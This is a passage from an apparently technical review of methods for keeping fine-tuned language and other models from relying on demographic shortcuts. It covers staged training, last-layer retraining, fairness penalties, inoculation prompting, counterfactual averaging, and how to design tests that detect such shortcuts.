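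For the reviews with gender labels, the preliminary stage raised average sentiment F1 from 67.0 to between 68.1 and 68.6. But the control model reached 68.0, so most of the improvement came from training on more reviews. On topic classification, the control did slightly better than the models trained to predict gender. After further experiments, Hung and colleagues concluded that the gains did not come from demographic knowledge. For BELIEFSIM, a similar control would keep the survey questions but randomly reassign the answers among groups.

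### Limiting what a model learns from skewed X-rays

An earlier form of two-stage training was meant to keep the attribute out of the frozen representation. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues wanted to diagnose congestive heart failure using training data in which the diagnosis was perfectly correlated with an attribute such as age over 63. They first trained a network to recognise pneumonia in data where pneumonia was unrelated to the attribute. They then froze every layer except the last, which they trained on the skewed heart failure data. They expected this to work because some signs, such as fluid in the lungs, help diagnose both conditions.

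The next table shows AUROC on test patients among whom heart failure was unrelated to the attribute. In joint training, the network learned both diagnoses at once. The last column shows how well the staged network's heart failure score predicted the attribute, so 0.5 would be ideal.

| Skewed attribute | All layers trained on skewed data | Joint training | Separate stages | Attribute predicted from staged score |
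|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Sex | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Body mass index | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Race | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.82 | – |
| Pacemaker | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.86 | – |

Training in separate stages gave clearly better results than training every layer on the skewed data. It also outperformed joint training by eight points for age, sex and body mass index, but by almost nothing for race and pacemakers. The test set had only 111 patients, so these estimates are uncertain. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the staged result on age is 0.73 to 0.92.

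Part of the improvement came from additional data. Before training to detect pneumonia, the staged network had trained on two large public X-ray collections that were not used for the network in the second column. With that extra training, a network that updated every layer on the skewed data reached 0.71 for age, 0.71 for sex and 0.61 for body mass index. Compared with that network, the staged approach was much better for age and body mass index, but only two points better for sex.

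Freezing the representation did not remove the shortcut. When sex was the skewed attribute, the staged network's score still predicted a patient's sex better than it predicted heart failure. Training on pneumonia without a sex skew does not reward relying on sex, but it also does not remove features such as breast tissue from the representation.

Jabbour and colleagues also tested the method with skewed pneumonia data, using the strength of an image-blurring filter as an artificial attribute. The method still worked when the filter was weakly correlated with pneumonia. But when the correlation was strong and the filter was easy to detect, performance fell almost to that of a network trained entirely on the skewed target data.

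BELIEFSIM's survey stage has the opposite purpose, because it trains the belief head to represent differences between groups. The X-ray results therefore don't imply that freezing such a head will prevent a shortcut.

### Retraining only the last layer

Another approach is to train the whole model on skewed data and then retrain only the last layer on balanced data. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, after finding that models often learn the real evidence even when they rely mainly on a shortcut. They trained one network to distinguish water birds from land birds, using images in which 95% of the birds appeared on a matching background. For the worst-scoring combination of bird and background, its accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary images but 93.7% when the background was removed. The network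 had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave the background too much weight.

They tested the method on text with BERT. On the CivilComments toxicity data, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 55.6% to 70.1%, about the same as Group DRO (69.9%), but lowered average accuracy from 92.1% to 87.2%. On another dataset, models judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are the shortcut. There, worst-group accuracy rose from 65.9% to 74.7% and average accuracy barely changed.

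This method needs much less demographically labeled data than balancing the entire training set does. But it can't recover evidence that the model never learned. When Kirichenko and colleagues combined a very simple shortcut that always matched the label with a much harder real feature, they could not reliably recover the real feature from the network's representation.

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied last-layer re-training to medical data. They found that it could improve accuracy for the worst group but left the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

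Some later studies reported improvements even when the data for the last layer seemed as unbalanced as the original training data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested whether the separate stage helped by itself. They kept the amount of data constant and varied the size of the smaller cells independently for each stage, from 5% to 100% of the size of the larger ones. They tested BERT on two text datasets and another network on two image datasets.

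Retraining the last layer generally improved worst-group accuracy only when the retraining data were better balanced than the original training data. When they were less balanced, accuracy usually fell. On CivilComments, a model with a retrained last layer did about as well as one trained entirely on data with the same balance as the retraining set. Separating the stages mainly made it possible to change the balance without retraining the whole model, and had little benefit of its own.

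Hill and colleagues also explain how a method called automatic feature reweighting can help without group labels. It weights each example in the retraining data in proportion to

exp(−γ p̂)

where p̂ is the probability that the original model gave to the correct label and γ is a constant. Suppose a model relies only on gender and gives the correct label a probability of 95% when the person fits the training pattern and 5% otherwise. With γ at about 3.3, each example that contradicts the pattern counts 19 times as much as one that fits it. This exactly balances data with a 95% skew. If the model has also learned from the content, the method has the same weakness as Just Train Twice.

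### Separate adapters for demographic information

Developers can also put the effect of demographics in an adapter, a small set of added weights that they train separately and can switch off. A debiasing adapter corrects an unwanted association, so developers can, for example, turn it on for a hiring task and off for a medical task where sex is relevant. An adapter can instead contain the useful effects of demographics while the main model learns only from the text.

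*When Does Demographic Information Help?* uses this second design to predict how individual people judge hate speech, and reverses the order of BELIEFSIM's stages. It trains a classifier on the text and freezes it, then trains an adapter on the text and the annotator's demographics. The final scores are

z = z_text + α r

where z_text contains the text classifier's scores for each label, r is the adapter's correction and α controls the size of the correction. The value of α depends on how uncertain the text classifier is:

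α = σ((u − τ) / T)

Here u is 0 if the classifier assigns all probability to one label and 1 if it assigns equal probability to every label. τ sets the value of u around which the correction takes effect, and T sets how sharply it does so. With τ = 0.5 and T = 0.1, for example, the model would apply 99% of the correction when the text-based probability of hate speech is 50%, but only about 10% when it is 95%. Unlike BELIEFSIM's belief vector, this correction can vary with the text.

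The table shows AUROC for two models similar to BERT. The offensiveness data come from the same 262 annotators whose ratings Orlikowski and colleagues used.

| Model and task | Text only | Demographics added to the input | Separate adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet, hate speech | 0.871 | 0.872 | 0.874 |
| ToxDect-RoBERTa, hate speech | 0.869 | 0.868 | 0.870 |
| BERTweet, offensiveness | 0.716 | 0.739 | 0.757 |
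| ToxDect-RoBERTa, offensiveness | 0.717 | 0.715 | 0.737 |

The adapter did best in every case, but its gains on hate speech were very small. The hate speech test set contained only new annotators and new comments, so the models could not benefit from identifying people by their profiles.

The study also tests shuffled demographic information, a control that BELIEFSIM lacks. On a split of the data where the researchers expected demographics to help, real demographic information raised AUROC from 0.647 to 0.660, while shuffled information lowered it to 0.645. On a less favourable split, the real information made no difference.

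Limiting the correction to uncertain texts might not prevent a shortcut. The adapter still learns from demographics and target labels together, so it can learn a skew in its training data. The model then applies the correction most strongly to ambiguous texts, where a demographic shortcut also changes the most predictions.

### When the target data are skewed

Training in separate stages can't correct a misleading correlation in the target labels if the frozen representation still reveals the group. Suppose a study recruits its older participants through a fact-checking newsletter and its younger ones through a conspiracy forum. For a typical claim, 20% of the older participants and 80% of the younger ones answer "true". With equal numbers in each group, the claim head can lower its loss by learning to shift the odds by a factor of 4 based on group, the same kind of shift the attorney classifier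 learned.

If the claim's content alone gives a 50% chance of "true", the model will predict 80% for a younger person and 20% for an older one, even if the survey stage has taught it exactly how both age groups answer the World Values Survey. The error comes from the target labels, which the head has learned correctly.

Skewed data in the label stage can also make a model confidently wrong. When Matton and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies with a 95% gender skew, the models' confidence on a test set with the skew reversed differed from their accuracy by an average of 57 percentage points. After balanced training, the difference was 7 points. They trained in only one stage, but training a head on frozen features that clearly indicate gender would reward it for using gender in the same way.

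BELIEFSIM did not test two-stage training under such a skew. In the larger of its two original studies, every participant judged the same 100 claims, so no group received more of the believable ones, and any differences between groups came from how participants answered. A direct test would add an artificial correlation between group and answer to the claim-stage training data, then reverse it in the test data.

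Freezing can still help if the representation contains strong evidence about the task and only weak information about the group, as the X-ray results for age suggest. Where the group is easy to identify, developers also need balanced target data or another correction. Making this correction requires less training in a two-stage setup, because developers can retrain a small head without repeating the survey stage. To simulate real people, however, they need a representative sample instead of a balanced one, so that the model keeps any real difference between the groups.

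## Corrections during training and at prediction time

Developers can also correct a shortcut without editing the training texts or their labels. They can add a penalty to the loss, change the instructions that accompany the training examples, average a trained model's predictions over edited inputs, or adjust its outputs.

### Penalising information about the attribute

Ordinary fine-tuning attaches no cost to using gender. A penalty adds one:

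total loss = −log p(y | x) + α × penalty

where α sets the strength of the penalty.

In adversarial training, a second head tries to predict the attribute from the model's internal representation. Training lowers this head's loss, L_s, in the usual way. The layers that produce the representation have a different objective, which is to minimise

L_y − λ L_s

where L_y is the loss on the target label and λ (here just a constant) sets the strength of the penalty. A gradient reversal layer achieves this with a change of sign. Training calculates how the representation would have to change to make gender easier to predict, and the layer multiplies that signal by −1 before passing it back. The second head therefore gets better at recognising gender while the rest of the model makes gender harder to recognise. If half the people are women and the representation hides gender completely, the head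 can only guess, and its loss is 0.69. But the representation only has to defeat this particular head, so a stronger classifier may still be able to read gender from it.

Developers can also compare the groups directly. A common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is the largest difference between the averages of a function on two sets of numbers, across a chosen class of smooth functions. With a suitable class, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

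*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes two training penalties. The marginal penalty is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between a model's predictions for men and for women. The conditional penalty is the MMD between predictions for men and women with the same label, such as male and female attorneys.

The right penalty depends on whether the label or the text came first. A person's occupation shapes what their biography says, so the conditional penalty is appropriate for predicting occupation from biographies. The marginal penalty is appropriate when the text comes first and an outside factor links the attribute to the label. For example, readers decide whether a product review is helpful after reading it, and book buyers might both write more cheerful reviews and vote "helpful" more often.

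Veitch and colleagues tested this with BERT on clothing reviews. They altered the words "the" and "a" to carry an artificial signal that correlated with the review's score, then reversed the signal and measured the share of predicted labels that changed. The conditional penalty, which suits these data, reduced that share to 1.4% with little effect on accuracy. The marginal penalty reduced it to 2.8% at best, and strong versions of the penalty greatly reduced accuracy. In another test where the label came before the text, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to the shortcut than it was with no penalty.

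Even the right penalty does not guarantee that a prediction stays the same when the attribute changes. It matches the distributions of predictions across groups, and these can be identical even when individual predictions still depend on gender. If the penalty is too strong, a model can also satisfy it trivially by giving every input the same label. Some heavily penalised models did this in a test on pairs of sentences, which brought their worst-group accuracy to zero.

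The conditional penalty may be hard to estimate on a badly skewed dataset because developers usually calculate it on small batches during training. With a 95% skew, female attorneys make up 2.5% of the data, so a batch of 32 contains 0.8 of them on average, and about 45% of batches contain none.

### Why hiding an attribute can cost accuracy

If a representation contains no information about gender, any classifier that uses it must predict "attorney" equally often for men and women. When the real rates differ, some of those predictions have to be wrong. Suppose the classifier predicts "attorney" for a share q of each group. Its error rate in a group is at least the distance between q and that group's real rate, so

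error(men) + error(women) ≥ |rate(men) − rate(women)|

*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) gives the same result for the worse-off group, whose error rate must be at least half the gap. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves a related lower bound on the combined error, which rises as the representation reveals less about the attribute.

In the example with a 95% skew, 95% of the men and 5% of the women are attorneys, so the two error rates must add up to at least 90 percentage points, an average of 45% on the training data. For diabetes rates of 12% and 7%, the minimum total is only 5 points, which most real classifiers exceed anyway.

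The conditional penalty avoids this problem in principle. A perfect classifier predicts "attorney" for every attorney of either gender, so its penalty is zero even if attorneys are much more common in one gender than the other.

Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, solved it by combining a penalty with reweighting. They gave each combination of attribute and label the weight w(s, y) from the earlier section on balancing data, then minimised

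Σ w × loss + α × MMD²

where the MMD compares the weighted representations of the two groups. After weighting, half of the men and half of the women are attorneys, so matching the groups no longer requires the model to discard information about occupation. Without the weights, the penalty would lead to inaccurate models. Reweighting alone would remove the shortcut given enough data, but with noisy results. The penalty reduces that noise by ruling out many of the models that rely on the attribute. As with other ways of balancing the data, this works only when the difference in rates is irrelevant to the task.

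### A current example with tables

Researchers still use gradient reversal. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a model for tabular data rather than a language model. The model reads a table of labeled examples along with new rows and predicts the missing labels in one pass, without further training.

The researchers pretrained their model, FairTFM, on artificial tables. For each table, they chose a random column as the sensitive attribute, removed it from the ordinary inputs, and used gradient reversal to discourage the model from representing it. A user can then mark an attribute such as gender as sensitive in the solved examples and doesn't need to supply it for the new people.

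On 120 prediction tasks from US census surveys, FairTFM reduced three standard measures of unfairness by 32% to 75% compared with the strongest ordinary model of this kind, but its accuracy was 2% to 11% lower. Larger values of λ gave fairer but less accurate predictions. Some of the lost accuracy may be due to the small size of FairTFM's network, which was chosen to isolate the effect of the fairness training.

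In an income task, classifiers trained to recover gender, race or age from the model's representation had an average AUROC of 0.542 for FairTFM at the highest setting of λ, compared with 0.746 for a similar model without the penalty. The penalty therefore removed most of the information these classifiers could find. These results provide little evidence of how well the same method would work on biographies, where information about gender is spread across many words.

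### Asking for the shortcut during training

In inoculation prompting, developers train the model on examples that include an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour or a description of the pattern behind it. They leave this text out when they use the model. For the skewed biographies, they might write in the training prompt that men in this dataset are usually attorneys and women are usually paralegals.

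The proposed explanation is that a model that already follows the instruction has less to learn from the skew. As calculated earlier, once a model predicts from gender on data with a 95% skew, the average push from each example falls by about four-fifths. Training should then do less to build the association into the model's behaviour when the instruction is absent.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the effect by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on maths questions answered in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to write in both Spanish and capitals. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered other questions in English, often still in capitals.

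In a test of the explanation, a smaller model was first taught that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A second character, Alice, who wrote in capitals, gave weaker protection against capitals, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

### The restaurant-review experiment

In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a non-demographic shortcut in classification. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Each prompt listed the subjects the review mentioned, such as food or service. The shortcut was the mention of ambiance. In the training data, every review that mentioned it had a score of 3 or 4, and every other review had a score of 0, 1 or 2.

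The test set reversed the correlation, so reviews that mentioned ambiance had lower scores. The researchers averaged the accuracy for each score over at least ten training runs. They tried six inoculation prompts, including "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews."

Models trained with an inoculation prompt did much better on the reversed test than both the original model and models fine-tuned without one. The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the skewed training. Even training with the worst prompt worked substantially better than ordinary training followed by a corrective instruction at test time.

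Prompts that linked higher scores to reviews about food or shoe size worked much worse than those about ambiance, so the benefit did not come merely from using different prompts in training and testing. Describing the correlation also worked better than telling the model to give reviews about ambiance higher scores. In a second experiment, with food as the shortcut and no list of subjects in the prompt, inoculation again did better than the alternatives.

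### Choosing an inoculation prompt

Wichers and colleagues proposed fine-tuning with the prompt that most strongly brings out the shortcut in the original model. For each prompt, they measured how much more accurate the original model was on data that matched the training correlation than on data that reversed it. This difference correlated at 0.90 with accuracy on the reversed test after fine-tuning with that prompt.

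The comparison covered only six inoculation prompts and a few neutral or unrelated ones, so part of the correlation may reflect the difference between relevant and irrelevant instructions. In three other settings, including flattery and toxic replies, the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.69. In a fourth, none of the prompts brought out the unwanted behaviour in the original model, so the method gave no guidance.

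They also suggested a simple formula for the result:

reliance after training = initial reliance + k × (R − P)

Here R is the level of reliance on the shortcut that the training data reward, P is the original model's reliance when given the inoculation prompt, and k is how much of the change carries over to ordinary prompts. Suppose initial reliance is 10, R is 80 and k is 1. Without an inoculation prompt, P is also 10 and training raises reliance to 80. A prompt that raises P to 60 limits final reliance to 30, and one that raises P to 80 prevents any increase.

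The formula applies in the same way to wanted behaviour, which can cause problems. In one experiment, researchers wanted a model to learn empathy but not playfulness. Asking for playful responses during training prevented the model from learning either, probably because playful responses also tend to be empathetic. For biographies, an instruction that lets the model predict most labels from gender could similarly make it learn less about the work people do.

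### Whether inoculation would work for demographics

Neither of these studies tested a demographic attribute. An instruction to treat men as attorneys might have little effect, because developers train many chat models to avoid stereotypes. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that inoculation prompts often failed to bring out harmful behaviour, and suggested that the original model may have been refusing the request.

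The shortcut may also return. Wichers and colleagues' inoculated model was less accurate when a test prompt again described the link between ambiance and sentiment. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts were more likely to bring back a suppressed behaviour if they put the model in an internal state similar to the one during inoculated training, and that this similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity of wording did.

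Instructions meant to prevent a shortcut could therefore trigger it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which uses an invented word to mark unwanted behaviour in training, found that negating the training instruction often brought the behaviour back. An instruction not to assume that men are attorneys might have the same effect, but nobody appears to have tested this.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) examines a possible remedy in which a small set of clean examples, 5% of the data, keeps ordinary prompts and the rest is inoculated. The effects varied between its six experiments. For a demographic shortcut, developers would have to decide which examples count as clean, and this may require attribute labels, which inoculation otherwise doesn't need.

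### Averaging over edited inputs

Developers can also leave the fine-tuned model unchanged and correct each prediction. In counterfactual test-time augmentation, a second model writes a version of the input for each value of the attribute, and the developers average the fine-tuned model's predictions for these versions. The edits are like those in counterfactual data augmentation, but the method doesn't require any retraining. Matton and colleagues define the corrected prediction as

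f(x) = Σ w_s × p(y | x edited to have attribute s)

where the weights w_s add up to one.

Take a biography whose content gives a 30% chance of "attorney". With a 95% skew, the fine-tuned model predicts 89% for the man's version and 2% for the woman's. Equal weights give

0.5 × 89% + 0.5 × 2% ≈ 46%

The result is now the same whether the original biography described a man or a woman, but it is still too high, because the content supports only 30%.

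| Chance of "attorney" from content alone | Man's version | Woman's version | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 1% | 34% |
| 30% | 89% | 2% | 46% |
| 50% | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| 70% | 98% | 11% | 54% |
| 90% | 99% | 32% | 66% |

Averaging the predictions for the two versions with fixed weights keeps the order of the content probabilities, because stronger evidence for "attorney" raises both predictions. AUROC depends only on this order, so equal weights give the best AUROC possible without using gender, if the model's assumptions hold. However, the averages are closer to 50% than the content probabilities are.

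The distortion can also change labels when the shifts for men and women differ in size. With the natural skew between attorneys and paralegals, a biography whose content gives a 45% chance of "attorney" has an average probability of 52%, so a 50% cut-off wrongly labels it "attorney".

### Choosing the weights

The correct weight for the man's version is the share of men among training examples with the same content. In the example, 30% of such people are attorneys, of whom 95% are men, and 70% are paralegals, of whom 5% are men. The weight is therefore 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.32, and the corrected prediction is

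0.32 × 89% + 0.68 × 2% ≈ 30%

Someone who has only the trained model can't calculate this share directly. Matton and colleagues estimate it from the probability the model assigns to the text of each version. If the model learned during fine-tuning that texts with this content are usually about women, it should assign a higher probability to the woman's version. This method requires a model that learned to predict the input text as well as the label.

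The next table shows the average results for six models on the reversed test. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

| Correction | All-words loss: AUROC | Calibration error | Label-only loss: AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.271 | 0.572 | 0.378 | 0.506 |
| Equal weights | 0.913 | 0.176 | 0.945 | 0.151 |
| Gender removed from the text | 0.919 | 0.079 | 0.942 | 0.117 |
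| Weights from text probabilities | 0.930 | 0.051 | 0.814 | 0.229 |
| Balanced training instead | 0.938 | 0.067 | 0.945 | 0.078 |

For models trained only on the label, equal weights raised AUROC from 0.378 to 0.945, the same as training on balanced data. Calibration error was still almost twice as high as with balanced data, as the distorted probabilities in the worked example suggest. Weights from text probabilities did worse on these models, which had not been trained to predict the text, but gave the best calibration for models trained on all the words.

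Matton and colleagues also propose a way to choose between the two kinds of weights without labelled test data. Their method uses weights based on text probabilities only if the shortcut is strong, those weights do not favour the same gender in nearly every case, and they rise and fall with the evidence for the label. Otherwise it uses equal weights. On the reversed occupation test, this method matched the better choice for both kinds of training.

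A simpler correction, which subtracts each gender's average score, raised the AUROC of the label-only models to 0.613 on the reversed test set. Most men in that set are paralegals, so their average score is low partly because of their work, and subtracting it removes real evidence as well as the shortcut. On the balanced test set, which doesn't have this problem, the same correction reached 0.927.

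### Limits of the averaging method

Averaging can remove the shift due to gender, but it can't add knowledge that the model never learned. In the maths-grading task, where the shortcut was someone's stated opinion of the solution, averaging with equal weights raised the label-only models' AUROC from 0.077 to 0.676, while balanced training reached 0.791. One possible reason for the gap is that the models learned little about checking solutions because the shortcut was so strong.

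The results for occupations also varied in a way the theory doesn't predict. With a milder 75% skew, equal weights reached only 0.886, compared with 0.947 for balanced training. Because the researchers trained each model once per setting, chance may explain part of this variation.

The method relies on several assumptions:

- The developers know the shortcut and all its possible values.
- The editor changes every sign of the attribute and nothing relevant to the label.
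- Content and attribute are independent among people with the same label.
- Only the link between attribute and label differs between training and use.

If the training correlation still holds, the correction discards useful information. On the matched test, equal weights lowered AUROC from 0.992 to 0.945. The computation needed to run the model also grows with the number of attribute values. Two genders require two predictions per person, and the 240 combinations of gender, age, race and education in the earlier example would require 240.

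### Adjusting the outputs of closed models

Some companies let users see a model's answers and some of their probabilities, but not its weights or internal representations. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, developed a method for such models. It adjusts the outputs to meet a chosen fairness criterion, such as one of these:

- Statistical parity requires the model to predict each label equally often for every group.
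- Equalised odds requires people with the same true label to have the same chance of each prediction, whatever their group.

An adjustment can sometimes undo a shortcut exactly. With a 95% skew, for example, a developer can replace the 50% cut-off with cut-offs of 95% for men and 5% for women, both of which correspond to a 50% chance based on the content alone. If content and gender are independent among people with the same occupation, this adjustment also achieves equalised odds, whatever the share of women in each occupation.

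Statistical parity would instead require the model to classify equal shares of men and women as attorneys, which reduces accuracy in the same way as a penalty that hides gender completely.

Xian and colleagues' method doesn't require a new person's group or any change to the language model. Developers prompt the model to predict both the label and the group, then use the predicted probabilities as inputs to a small classifier. They train this classifier on examples with known labels and groups, using an existing algorithm that enforces the fairness criterion.

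They tested the method on GPT-4o and three open models, using five datasets that included Bias in Bios. It generally balanced accuracy and fairness better than making no correction. In an income task with fewer than 1,000 training examples, it also did better than fair classifiers trained on the open models' internal representations. Its classifier used four input numbers, compared with 4,096 for the smallest model's representation, so it was less likely to overfit. With more data, the method's performance levelled off and the other classifiers did better.

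Asking the model to predict the group usually helped, but not for Bias in Bios, where the probabilities for the 28 occupations were enough to identify a person's gender with a balanced accuracy of 87.7%. This doesn't prove that GPT-4o or the other models used gender to predict occupations, since men and women in that dataset do have different jobs.

A model can meet a fairness criterion while using gender, so developers would still need a swap test. They also need enough examples in the small groups, because with only 25 female attorneys, an estimated true positive rate of 50% has a standard error of 10 percentage points.

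### What each correction needs

| Correction | Task labels | Attribute information | Access to the model | Extra model calls per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the loss | For all training examples | Recorded for each training example | Weights | None |
| Inoculation prompt | For all training examples | A description of the shortcut | Weights or a fine-tuning service | None |
| Averaging over edits | None beyond those used for the original fine-tuning | All possible values and a way to edit them | Label probabilities, plus text probabilities for model-based weights | Usually one edit and one more prediction for each additional value |
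| Output adjustment | For a smaller sample | Recorded for that sample | Label probabilities | Usually at least one to predict the group |

Before fine-tuning, a developer who has the attribute for every person can use a penalty, though balancing the data is simpler and has better evidence for language models. Inoculation takes little effort to try when nobody has recorded the attribute but the developers know what the shortcut is. Averaging suits a model that someone else has already trained, provided that the attribute is easy to edit. No study appears to have compared all four approaches on the same skewed dataset.

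Most of these corrections don't suit simulated survey respondents. Averaging over age groups, for instance, gives an older and a younger persona the same answer. If the developers have representative answers for each group, they can instead adjust the model's outputs to match those answers. In the earlier example of participants recruited through a newsletter and a forum, the model predicted "true" for 20% of older and 80% of younger people. If a representative sample showed 50% in both groups, multiplying the older group's odds by 4 and dividing the younger group's by 4 would correct the error. If the real rates were 45% and 55%, a smaller adjustment would preserve that difference.

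## Measuring generalisation to new people, groups and datasets

Whether a test can detect a demographic shortcut depends on who is in the test set, how the demographic attribute relates to the label in that set, and what the researchers measure.

### Accuracy when the skew changes

Suppose attorneys and paralegals are equally common, and 95% of people fit the pattern that men are attorneys and women are paralegals. The table compares a rule that uses only gender with two invented alternatives. One uses only job content and is right for 80% of people in each combination of gender and occupation. The other uses both gender and job content, and is right for 96% of the people who fit the pattern and 60% of those who don't.

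| Rule | Similar data | Balanced data | Reversed data | Minority cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender only | 95% | 50% | 5% | 0% |
| Content only | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Content and gender | 94% | 78% | 62% | 60% |

The first column shows the results on an ordinary test set. The content-only rule scores lowest there, and a developer choosing by these scores would pick the gender-only rule. That rule is the least accurate of the three wherever fewer than 80% of people fit the pattern.

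If the two minority cells are equally accurate, and the two majority cells are too, a single formula gives all these figures:

accuracy = a × A_fit + (1 − a) × A_other

Here a is the share of people who fit the training pattern, A_fit is the accuracy for those people and A_other is the accuracy for everyone else. A developer who has measured both accuracies can calculate the result for any value of a without collecting another test set.

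The calculation assumes that only the link between attribute and label changes, an assumption that Matton and colleagues state formally. They consider all datasets that match the training data in how common each occupation is, the mix of job content within each occupation, and how texts express content and gender, but in which P(gender | occupation) can take any value. They call a predictor shortcut-invariant if its expected loss is the same on all these datasets. A model that always predicts 50% is shortcut-invariant, so a useful model must also be accurate. Real datasets usually differ in other ways, so a drop in accuracy on a new one may have nothing to do with a shortcut.

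Balanced test sets also make the estimates for the smallest cells more precise. Matton and colleagues' matched test set had 582 biographies, of which 15 described female attorneys and 15 described male paralegals. The balanced version had about 145 in each cell. If a model is right about half of the people in a cell, the standard error of its estimated accuracy is 13 percentage points with 15 people and 4 points with 145. Estimating accuracy to within 10 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 96 people per cell. A balanced set would need 384 people in total, compared with about 3,800 for a random sample with a 95% skew.

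### What group measures can detect

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any cell:

worst-group accuracy = min over s, y of P(ŷ = y | s, y)

where s is the attribute value, y is the true label and ŷ is the model's prediction. Statistical parity difference (SPD) compares how often two groups, A and B, receive a particular prediction, usually the favourable one:

SPD = |P(ŷ = 1 | A) − P(ŷ = 1 | B)|

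Equal opportunity difference (EOD) makes the same comparison only among people whose true label is 1, so it is the gap in true positive rates:

EOD = |P(ŷ = 1 | A, y = 1) − P(ŷ = 1 | B, y = 1)|

The next table shows these measures for four invented classifiers on data with a 95% skew. A 1 means "attorney", and SPD and EOD are in percentage points.

| Classifier | Accuracy | SPD | EOD | Worst-group accuracy |
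|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 90 | 0 | 100% |
| Uses only gender | 95% | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| Calls every man an attorney but is always right about women | 97.5% | 95 | 0 | 0% |
| Calls everyone an attorney | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0% |

SPD is a poor test for a shortcut. A perfect classifier has an SPD of 90 points, because 95% of the men and 5% of the women are attorneys, while a classifier that ignores its input has an SPD of zero.

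EOD is more useful, but a model that relies on gender can still have an EOD of zero. The third classifier ignores men's occupations, yet its EOD is zero because it misclassifies only paralegals. Its average odds difference, which averages the gaps in true and false positive rates, would be 50 points.

Worst-group accuracy is zero for all three flawed classifiers, even though the last one doesn't use gender at all. A low value can also come from noisy labels or difficult cases. A high value, measured on enough people, rules out a shortcut that causes many errors in one cell, but not a smaller shift in the model's probabilities, which a swap test could detect.

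### From new texts to new populations

Researchers can make a test harder by keeping more of what it contains out of the training data. Each choice supports a different claim.

| Kept out of training | What a good result supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Some texts | The model works on new texts from known people | The model learned individuals' habits |
| Some people | It works on new people from the same study | It learned the usual answer to each text or question |
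| Some combinations of attributes | It can combine what it learned about separate attributes | The same people belong to training and test groups |
| A whole group | It works on a group without training examples | The group resembles others in the training data |
| A whole study or site | It works with different recruitment, wording or records | Both datasets have the same skew |

Demographic attributes helped Orlikowski and colleagues' models with known annotators but barely with new ones, so the conclusion depended on which of the first two splits they used. A new-person split can still be too easy. BELIEFSIM's two-stage models did well on new participants, but the claims those participants judged were already in the training data. Keeping both the people and the questions out of training avoids both problems.

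In a new-person split, the number of people matters more than the number of ratings, because one person's ratings tend to be similar. If each person gives m ratings and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, n ratings are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The intimacy data had 53 test annotators with about 48 ratings each, or roughly 2,500 in total. If ρ were 0.1, these would be worth only about 450 independent ratings.

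Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, tested several kinds of split with one dataset of 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. The researchers mainly compared the predicted and real answer distributions using Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

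Fine-tuning brought the predicted distributions for new studies 26% closer to the real ones with Qwen2.5-14B and 30% closer with Llama 3 8B. Training on some versions of an experiment improved predictions for its other versions by 71%, and training on some of its questions improved predictions for the others by 49%. Training on 10% of an experiment's data reduced the error for new participants by 13%.

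The amount and kind of training data also differed between the splits, so these percentages don't show which splits are harder. The distance is calculated across everyone who saw the same version of an experiment, so a model can reduce it without learning how demographic groups differ.

### New combinations of attributes

In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can combine attributes they have learned separately. They used the World Values Survey answers of 2,012 people in Singapore to define 98 groups by sex, age, ethnicity and religion, alone or in pairs. They fine-tuned seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters to predict the most common answer in 50 of the groups, such as Buddhist women. They then tested the models on the other 48 groups, such as Chinese Buddhists.

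Average accuracy on the new combinations rose from 45.0% to 62.4%. GPT-4.1, without fine-tuning, scored 57.4%.

However, the training and test sets used the same 214 questions. For 49 of them (23%), every group had the same most common answer, so a model could get these right by learning one answer to each. The same strategy would often work on the rest. Many respondents also belonged to both training and test groups. For example, a Chinese Buddhist woman's answers counted towards those of Buddhist women in training and Chinese Buddhists in the test. A baseline that gives each question's most common training answer would show how much of the improvement depends on the group.

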